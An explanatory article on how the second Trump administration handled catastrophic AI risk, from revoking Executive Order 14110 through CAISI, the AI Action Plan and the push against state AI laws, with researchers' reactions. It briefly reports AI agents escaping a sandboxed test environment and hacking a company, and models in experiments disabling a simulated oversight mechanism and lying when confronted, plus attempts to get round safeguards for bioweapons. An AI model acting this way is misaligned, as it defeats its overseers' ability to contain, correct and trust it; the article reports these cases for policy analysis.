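# The second Trump administration on catastrophic AI risk, and how safety researchers have responded

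## Catastrophic AI risk and the federal policy before 2025

US policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has changed direction twice since 2023. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the companies building the largest AI models to report on them to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and his officials mostly described warnings of an AI catastrophe as overstated. Parts of his administration began to treat the strongest models as a security threat in spring 2026, after the AI company Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting flaws in software.

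Accounts differ on how far the second change went. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a May 2026 column in the newsletter Platformer, presented it as a near-complete reversal ("doomer" is a dismissive label for people who warn of AI catastrophe). Four months later, the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* described a divided administration and a president unconcerned about the pace of progress. Much of the alarm in that article came from safety researchers, people at companies, universities, institutes and non-profits who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it.

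### The risks in question

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, such as the power grid. Existential risk is the narrower chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters in this debate because a person can find extinction far-fetched and still take the risk of such a virus seriously.

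One route to such harm is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do damage. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that unidentified people had tried to get around its models' safeguards in order to build biological weapons, and one of the attempts led back to a military research complex. Nothing in the article suggests that a weapon was built. The worry is that AI could supply expertise, the lack of which has always been one of the barriers to making such weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would help.

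Loss of control is a different route, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The best-known recent sign of this risk came in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had broken out of the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and hacked a private company.

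Whether that episode was a loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it excludes lesser failures. The paper also notes that even an irrecoverable loss need not end in extinction, since people might survive at the margins of a world they no longer direct.

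*Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which loss of control comes in degrees, and cites a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A chatbot that gets past one of its own guardrails qualifies at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI had a loss of control in July 2026 by that definition, but probably not by the stricter one, since a single break-in is much less serious than a system that nobody can recover. An official who denies that loss of control has ever happened and a researcher who insists that it has may therefore be applying different definitions to the same facts.

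Loss of control can also happen without anything as dramatic as a break-in. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system's behaviour circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so or because they have come to trust it.

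Bengio and colleagues assess the active form by asking whether a system has the relevant capabilities, whether it tends to use them against human intentions, and whether its deployment gives it the access and permissions to do much harm. Laboratory experiments have produced crude versions of the behaviour. In one set, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements when confronted. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged in February 2026, five months before the OpenAI episode, that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, largely because agents still failed at long tasks.

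### What an executive order can and cannot do

Biden's rules took the form of an executive order, and much of what Trump replaced them with did too. An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Courts and Congress nonetheless accept the power as part of the office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014), an order has the force of law only if it rests on proper authority.

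In practice, an executive order binds the departments and agencies under the president. Only Congress can create a statute, so to place a duty on a private company, a president generally has to use a power that Congress has already delegated by law. A later president can revoke the order with a signature, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, according to the summary of Richards's primer in beSpacific's *CRS*.

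Biden's order has limited reach even within the government, because its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies. It only encourages them to consider certain steps.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, sets out eight principles. Seven of them have little to do with catastrophe and cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Severe risk comes under the first principle, safety and security, and the most relevant provisions are in section 4.

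These provisions turn on a defined term, the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that determine its outputs), that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
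- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last of these describes loss of control without using the term, so the idea was part of federal policy by 2023. A model met the definition even if the company gave it to users with safeguards against the dangerous uses.

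Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties within 90 days. Companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were protected from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

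A duty like this needs a trigger that a company can check, and "serious risk" is hard to check before a model exists. The order therefore used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write something better. The interim thresholds covered:

- any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, that took more than 10²³ operations;
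- any cluster in a single data centre, with fast links between its machines, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The reporting thresholds for clusters and models are consistent with each other. A cluster just large enough to be reported, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model just large enough to be reported. Real training runs fall short of the maximum and would take longer. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous in a way that a chatbot of the same size is not. This also shows the weakness of the method, since computing power indicates how big a model is but only roughly what it can do.

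The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over private industry for national defence. Because the order used a law about defence supply to require disclosure of safety tests, section 4.2 presents the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A further provision, on foreign customers who rent American cloud computing to train large models, relied on separate emergency powers and called only for proposed regulations.

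Section 4.2 of Biden's order did little more than require companies to give the government information. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, a company had to report the results of any red-team tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the influencing of events and self-replication. Platformer writes that the order instructed companies to perform safety tests and share the results before release, but that overstates the requirement, at least for the first phase. Section 4.2 did not require a licence, set a standard that a model had to pass or give the government power to delay a release.

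The order assigned the guidance to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency better known for measurement standards. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools to test for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

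The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the order, and placed it in NIST, although the sections of the order that assign this work do not name such an institute. The institute was the government's own team for examining advanced models. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). This voluntary arrangement helps to explain why the institute outlived the order, which was revoked on 20 January 2025 according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the relevant part of the US Code. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had been renamed again, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British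 counterpart.

### The offices and the people

Responsibility for AI in the Trump administration is spread over several offices, and some of the people have moved.

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology. Michael Kratsios leads it.
- David Sacks was the White House "AI and crypto czar" until 26 March 2026, when he announced his departure in an interview that Reuters reported. He had reached the 130-day limit on his type of appointment, according to The Daily Signal, and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Kratsios.
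- The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, houses CAISI and controls exports of advanced chips.
- The Treasury is under Scott Bessent, who also has a seat on the administration's AI task force, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Sean Cairncross held the post until November 2026, when the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.
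- Jay Clayton is the director of national intelligence. In October 2026 Trump put him in charge of that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The Force has no statutory authority, notes Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

The task force's name can mislead because "Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI in general since 29 September 2026. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

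### Events from January 2025 to December 2026

Trump has made AI policy mainly through executive orders and voluntary agreements, neither of which needs a vote in Congress. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's own list, includes a December 2025 order on a national policy framework and a June 2026 order on AI innovation and security. According to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026), the June order, number 14409, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement with six companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials were still settling its deadlines in December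 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Congress may have more influence from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave the Democrats a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | CounselStack |
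| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI | Platformer |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks against heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris | Platformer |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Platformer |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* |
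| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order on a national policy framework for AI | *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give CAISI early access to their models | Platformer |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Cameron |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discovers that its agents have escaped a test environment and hacked a company | Los Angeles Times |
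| 29 September 2026 | The White House and six companies sign the Accord | Robles |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force | Associated Press |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the Accord's signatories set deadlines for its controls | CNA |

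## What the administration repealed, renamed and kept in 2025

Only one of the administration's five main acts on AI in 2025, revoking Executive Order 14110, removed a safety duty that Biden had placed on AI companies. The other four mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. The Commerce Department renamed the government's testing team but kept it, and the AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. None of the five texts mentions human extinction or an AI catastrophe by name, though the Action Plan describes dangers that could lead to one.

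### The revocation of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148. The AI order was 59th in a list of rescissions that also covered unrelated subjects such as refugee resettlement and Arctic drilling. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later put the number of orders and memoranda rescinded by the first order at 78.

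The January order gives no reason for revoking Biden's AI order in particular. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and AI appears only in the title of the revoked order. The Action Plan gave an explanation six months later, saying that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" suggests that officials objected to the rules that might have followed at least as much as to the order itself.

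The main practical loss was the reporting duty on companies that trained the largest models. The Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to start requiring the reports, so the duty lasted less than a year even if the department met its deadline. The legal basis for the duty, the Defense Production Act, remained law, so a later president could try to use it to require reports again.

Much of what agencies had done under Biden's order did not end automatically. Trump told the directors of two White House councils to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". Some related policies also survived the day:

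- Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking. In March 2025 Trump informed Congress, in a letter that the White House sent with a copy of the revocation, that the emergency remained in effect.
- Biden had signed a separate order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It was not on Trump's list, and CounselStack dates its revocation to 23 July 2025.

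### Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new AI order. The reporting duty had already lost its legal basis on 20 January, but Platformer mistakenly writes that this second order "effectively ended safety testing requirements". The mistake is easy to make because the opening of the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", though none of its later sections revokes anything. Trump made the same mistake in December 2025, when he wrote that he had revoked Biden's policy "pursuant to" this order.

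The order gave senior White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the president's budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. It also required the advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

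This last instruction left room for parts of Biden's programme to continue. To keep a measure, officials had to argue that it did not hinder American dominance. The order lists national security among the purposes of that dominance, so they could defend testing whether a model can help build a weapon fairly easily. Work on bias or discrimination would have been harder to defend, since the only fault in AI systems that the order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order contains nothing about catastrophic risk, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

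Some advocates of AI safety adapted their case to these terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a Washington advocacy group, sent a comment to the Office of Science and Technology Policy in March, while officials were preparing the action plan. The group asked the White House to use the AI Safety Institute to protect national security, arguing that AI with advanced biological and cyber capabilities could do severe harm. It also said the institute could give the president's staff accurate information on how the risks were changing. Officials could accept this argument without believing that AI might escape human control.

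### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute's survival was uncertain for the first months of 2025, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that it would become CAISI. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote in July that the uncertainty had lasted until about a month and a half earlier.

Lutnick's explanation was hostile to the old institute. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant, because the companies had dealt with the institute voluntarily. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure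 to our national security standards". In an opinion piece published the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

The tasks that the department gave CAISI were less of a break with the past than Lutnick's words. They include:

- helping to write security guidelines and voluntary standards for AI;
- signing voluntary agreements with AI developers, and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
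- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and checking the latter for backdoors (hidden means of access) and other covert behaviour;
- representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The department told CAISI to concentrate its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is the closest the announcement comes to catastrophic risk. Loss of control is not on the list, although "such as" leaves room for it. The word "demonstrable" probably matters more, because a tester can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, whereas much of the concern about loss of control is about systems that do not exist yet. If CAISI tests only for risks that can already be demonstrated, it will be better at measuring cybersecurity risks than at anticipating loss of control.

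CAISI remained inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed at an advisory committee meeting that month. The old institute had signed memorandums of understanding with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, a news article on the change. The department's announcement neither mentions nor cancels these agreements, which did not depend on Biden's order. CAISI signed further agreements with companies in 2026.

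The announcement gives no figures for staff or budget, so it does not show whether CAISI could test more models than its predecessor or fewer. Ee and O'Brien thought resources were the main problem. They pointed out that Congress had never established CAISI in law, although members had proposed bills to do so. A future secretary could therefore close it about as easily as Lutnick had renamed it. CAISI's small budget in late 2026 suggests their concern about money was reasonable.

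Americans for Responsible Innovation focused on the office's functions when it responded to the new name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement on the group's website, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in a second article published in July, focused on the office's purpose and saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Both readings fit the text. CAISI kept the tests most relevant to weapons and hacking, but it also became the AI industry's main point of contact in the government and an opponent of regulation abroad. Neither role suits an office that may have to report bad news about a company's product.

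### What the Action Plan recommended on severe risk

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also serving as national security adviser. Its introduction is mostly about winning a "race to achieve global dominance" and calls Biden's AI policies "dangerous actions". It ends by committing to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which it says will take "constant vigilance".

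The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, as the law firm Steptoe noted. However, much of the substance of AI safety appears under other headings in the full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The plan's passage on frontier models warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argues that because American companies have the most capable models, any danger in those models is an early sign of what foreign adversaries will soon possess, so the government needs to understand such dangers as they appear. CAISI would lead the tests with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. The plan also calls for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and to keep their tests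 up to date.

Biden's list of dangerous AI abilities included weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The Action Plan kept the first two but dropped the third. Biden's order also required companies to report to the government about these dangers, while the plan has the government learn about them "in partnership with" companies, which are free to decline.

The plan is stricter on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone with harmful intentions could order parts of a dangerous virus. The plan would require all institutions that receive federal research funding to use suppliers that properly check each requested sequence against known threats and verify who the customer is. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also get a way to share data on suspicious customers. Although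 the rule would not cover private laboratories without federal funding, it is one of the few binding safeguards the administration proposed against a potentially catastrophic use of AI.

The third passage concerns research on why AI systems behave as they do. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, in three fields:

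- interpretability, the study of the internal processes that produce a model's outputs;
- control, the development of ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly;
- adversarial robustness, the ability of a system to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

The stated reason for this research is that military commanders cannot safely rely on a system where lives are at stake if they cannot predict what it will do. Safety researchers draw a broader conclusion from the same lack of understanding, that people could lose control of AI systems. The government could fund the research without settling who is right, because the experiments would be largely the same.

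Under the plan, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would also add AI failures to its incident-response playbooks, so that a malfunction does less damage to critical services. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for sharing warnings about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. New technical standards would protect the most sensitive data centres against attack by the most capable foreign governments.

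In 2025 the administration recognised the risk of misuse and gave named agencies work to do on it, so it is too strong to say that it ignored severe risk. However, it left out the possibility that an AI system itself could become the adversary.

The plan is a list of "recommended policy actions" with no legal force of its own, so publishing it did not create or end any duty on companies. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to begin carrying it out. Jenny Marron, director of policy and engagement at IAPS, observed that all three dealt with the parts of the plan that speed up AI development. She asked whether the security measures would get orders too, at a time when agencies were losing money and staff and would have to choose among their tasks.

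### Better than researchers had feared

Many safety researchers were pleasantly surprised by the plan. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #60* that the plan's safety measures were "a great step in the right direction" and "much better than might have been expected". In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy as thezvi, called it "a far better plan than I expected" and thought the proposals were far superior to the rhetoric around them. He was especially surprised that it included interpretability and control.

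Policy institutes were similarly positive. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, listed the section on testing frontier models first. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "cautiously promising" (Frazier, 2025, *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*). Onni Aarne of IAPS welcomed a proposal to explore checking the location of advanced chips to catch smugglers. He and a colleague had written the first full report on that idea a year earlier, so safety-minded researchers had already been promoting at least one of the plan's proposals.

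The Center for AI Safety praised the plan in comparison with the administration's "previous rhetorical disregard for AI safety", which set a low bar. Most of the reactions also came within days of the plan's publication, before any agency could have acted on it. Bullock stressed that its value would depend on what the White House and the agencies did with it, and Frazier thought that its ambitious scope might make it hard to carry out. Four months later the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, described the plan as "an ambitious foundation" but also as a high-level blueprint that left open who would carry out its measures and under what authority (CNAS 2025).

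Researchers who liked the plan also had specific complaints. Mowshowitz's most frequent objection was that its provisions "lack sufficient teeth". Oscar Delaney of IAPS found little in it about transparency from American developers, even though the models they use internally are ahead of anything an adversary has. He suggested legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The transparency gap follows from the revocation in January, when the government gave up its power to demand reports. The plan put nothing binding in its place.

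The plan promises a "supportive environment" for openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. The Center for AI Safety thought it would be bad policy to encourage companies to release such models if they had dangerous capabilities, but conceded that the plan's specific measures didn't go that far and mostly gave academic researchers more computing resources. It also worried that exporting American AI widely could give malicious actors dangerous capabilities unless buyers also adopted strong security.

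Oliver Guest and O'Brien, both at IAPS, came closest to pointing out that the plan omits loss of control. They thought that its focus on beating China played down the threat to both countries from powerful AI systems "operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that the two governments might agree to preserve features that make today's systems comparatively easy to supervise, though the plan contains nothing of this sort. For example, some models work through problems in ordinary human language, which lets people read their reasoning.

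### The order against state AI laws

The Action Plan had also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. But it promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". An earlier attempt in Congress to suspend state regulation of AI had failed after pushback, according to a summary of the plan by Georgetown University's CSET.

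Researchers disagreed about how worrying the clause was. Mowshowitz thought it would be fine if officials applied it to laws on algorithmic discrimination or to obstacles to building data centres, but alarming if they used it against bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which aimed to place safety duties on developers of the largest models. He noted that Trump had said at the plan's launch that "you can't have one state holding you up". Cara Labrador of IAPS accepted that conflicting state laws were a real problem, but she wanted any limits on the states to come with federal legislation on dangerous capabilities. She opposed taking money from states that had stepped in to fill a gap. Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, wrote that the clause could also alienate Republicans who value their states' independence.

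The order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 went further than the plan. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14365, calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives three reasons for acting against state laws:

- fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups;
- some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and the order claims that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may even lead models to produce false results;
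- some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

The order lists children, free expression, copyright and communities as things a national standard should protect, but it does not mention catastrophic risk.

No state law ended on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump instead directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

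- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states with such laws, unless the state agreed not to enforce them while it received the money.
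- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when existing consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws in conflict with the new policy.

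Under the order, the draft bill must leave alone state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres and a state's own use of AI, along with "other topics" to be decided later. Laws meant to prevent catastrophic harm are not among the named exemptions. The exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing or the Commerce Department from withholding broadband money.

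The instruction about reporting standards may matter most to safety researchers. The administration removed the federal duty to report in January, then raised the possibility of a new one in December, mainly as a way to override the states. If the Commission adopted a weak standard, or if the courts struck down state reporting laws before any federal standard existed, developers could end up with no binding duty to disclose their test results. The order does not require that outcome, and a strong national standard would arguably be better for safety than differing state laws, but the order sets no minimum for what developers would have to disclose.

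According to Platformer, Axios reported in April 2026 that Trump officials were also pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon pending bills that would impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies.

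## The administration's case that the warnings are exaggerated

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that governments were often too cautious about new technology, and that AI called for the opposite. By September 2026, Trump was calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Officials have made three claims that are easy to confuse but don't depend on each other: that the danger is not real, that it is real but manageable, and that regulation would make matters worse.

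### Vance in Paris

At the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had been in the title of an earlier meeting in the series. His main argument, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), was that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He compared AI to the steam engine, and said its future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

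Vance also said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company. Officials have repeated this charge of regulatory capture (the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain) ever since. As an example of how rules can hurt small firms, Vance cited the European Union's data protection law, which he said brought them endless compliance costs and led some to block European users.

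Vance acknowledged that AI could do harm. He said that authoritarian governments had used it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to stop adversaries from attaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He was also worried about censorship and ideological bias. But he objected to strict regulation of the companies building the technology, especially American ones.

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires developers to show that a technology is safe before using it widely. Permissionless innovation lets them go ahead by default, and governments deal with harms as they appear. This approach makes sense when people can see the harm and undo it, but it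 is much harder to defend for existential risk, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025, citing Reuters). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes the speech as a sign of a widening international rift over the future of AI.

### Kratsios on the "atmosphere of fear"

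Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made a similar case in February 2026 while leading the US delegation to the next summit in the series, the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In the White House's text of the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the summits' shift from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He said that too many international forums, such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". The UN was also setting up a 40-member advisory group on AI, modelled on its climate panel, according to SpaceDaily.

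Kratsios had been talking about fear for some time. In April 2025, in his first public remarks after the Senate confirmed him, he accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear" (Mathews, 2025, *Trump’s tech and science policy chief*). He complained to Fox News about a Biden-era "fixation on what I would call harms", and told the Senate Commerce Committee that the new administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness".

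He based his argument in New Delhi on a comparison with nuclear power, whose promise of abundance he said the world had left unrealised for decades. He thought AI policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" would do similar damage by weakening competition, protecting incumbents and shutting developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that governments could use safety as an excuse to centralise control, making it more likely that someone would use AI for tyranny.

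Kratsios accepted some regulation. He said rules protecting the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust, and he wanted a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. Beyond that, he preferred rules for particular uses and sectors, so that a medical regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in medicine. This works less well for the risks that safety researchers consider most serious, because a general-purpose model that could help someone design a virus, or that could escape its operators' control, does not belong to any one sector.

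He did not explain in the speech why he considered the risks speculative. He spoke almost entirely about the downsides of focusing on them, which gives someone who thinks the risks are likely little reason to feel reassured.

Kratsios also told the summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He said countries did not need to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. That would also be a reason not to sign statements like the one in Paris, which he did not mention.

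### Sacks on why "the Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, argued in more detail than any other official that the warnings were factually mistaken. He did so in a post on X on 9 August 2025, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered the next day. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the full text, with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen.

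Sacks started with the theory of a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In this theory, a model becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The improved version makes further improvements more quickly, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Sacks said that the opposite was happening, and gave three observations about the leading models:

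- they had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability;
- companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had taken off;
- models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks expected this competition to continue. He wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier but did not name them, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which five Sacks meant. Sacks estimated that openly released models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Quoting the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, he predicted a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI rather than "a single dominant AGI".

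His last argument was that AI still depended on people. He wrote that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and that someone had to give them context and instructions, check the output and repeat the process until the result was useful. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Lichtenberg thought the evidence on jobs was less reassuring, and cited a survey that linked nearly half of a surge in layoffs in July 2025 to AI and "technological updates".

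Sacks was less certain than the phrase "were wrong" suggests. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee the market would stay competitive. He also feared a dystopian "marriage of corporate and state power" in which governments used AI companies' safety teams for censorship. He thought having several strong companies would make that harder, which helps explain why he disliked rules that might leave only a few.

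The observation that companies kept overtaking one another is decent evidence that none had pulled irreversibly ahead by August 2025, but weaker evidence about what would happen later. Several companies could also speed up together by using their own models for research, and their models would then stay close in capability even during very fast progress.

Many warnings do not depend on one model taking over. A terrorist would need only one sufficiently capable model, and cheap open models could make it easier to get one. Competition can also make passive loss of control more likely. Sacks made a good argument against one catastrophe scenario, but presented it as an argument against "Doomer narratives" in general. His point about human direction also described the models of 2025, not a permanent limit. Eleven months later, OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped a test environment.

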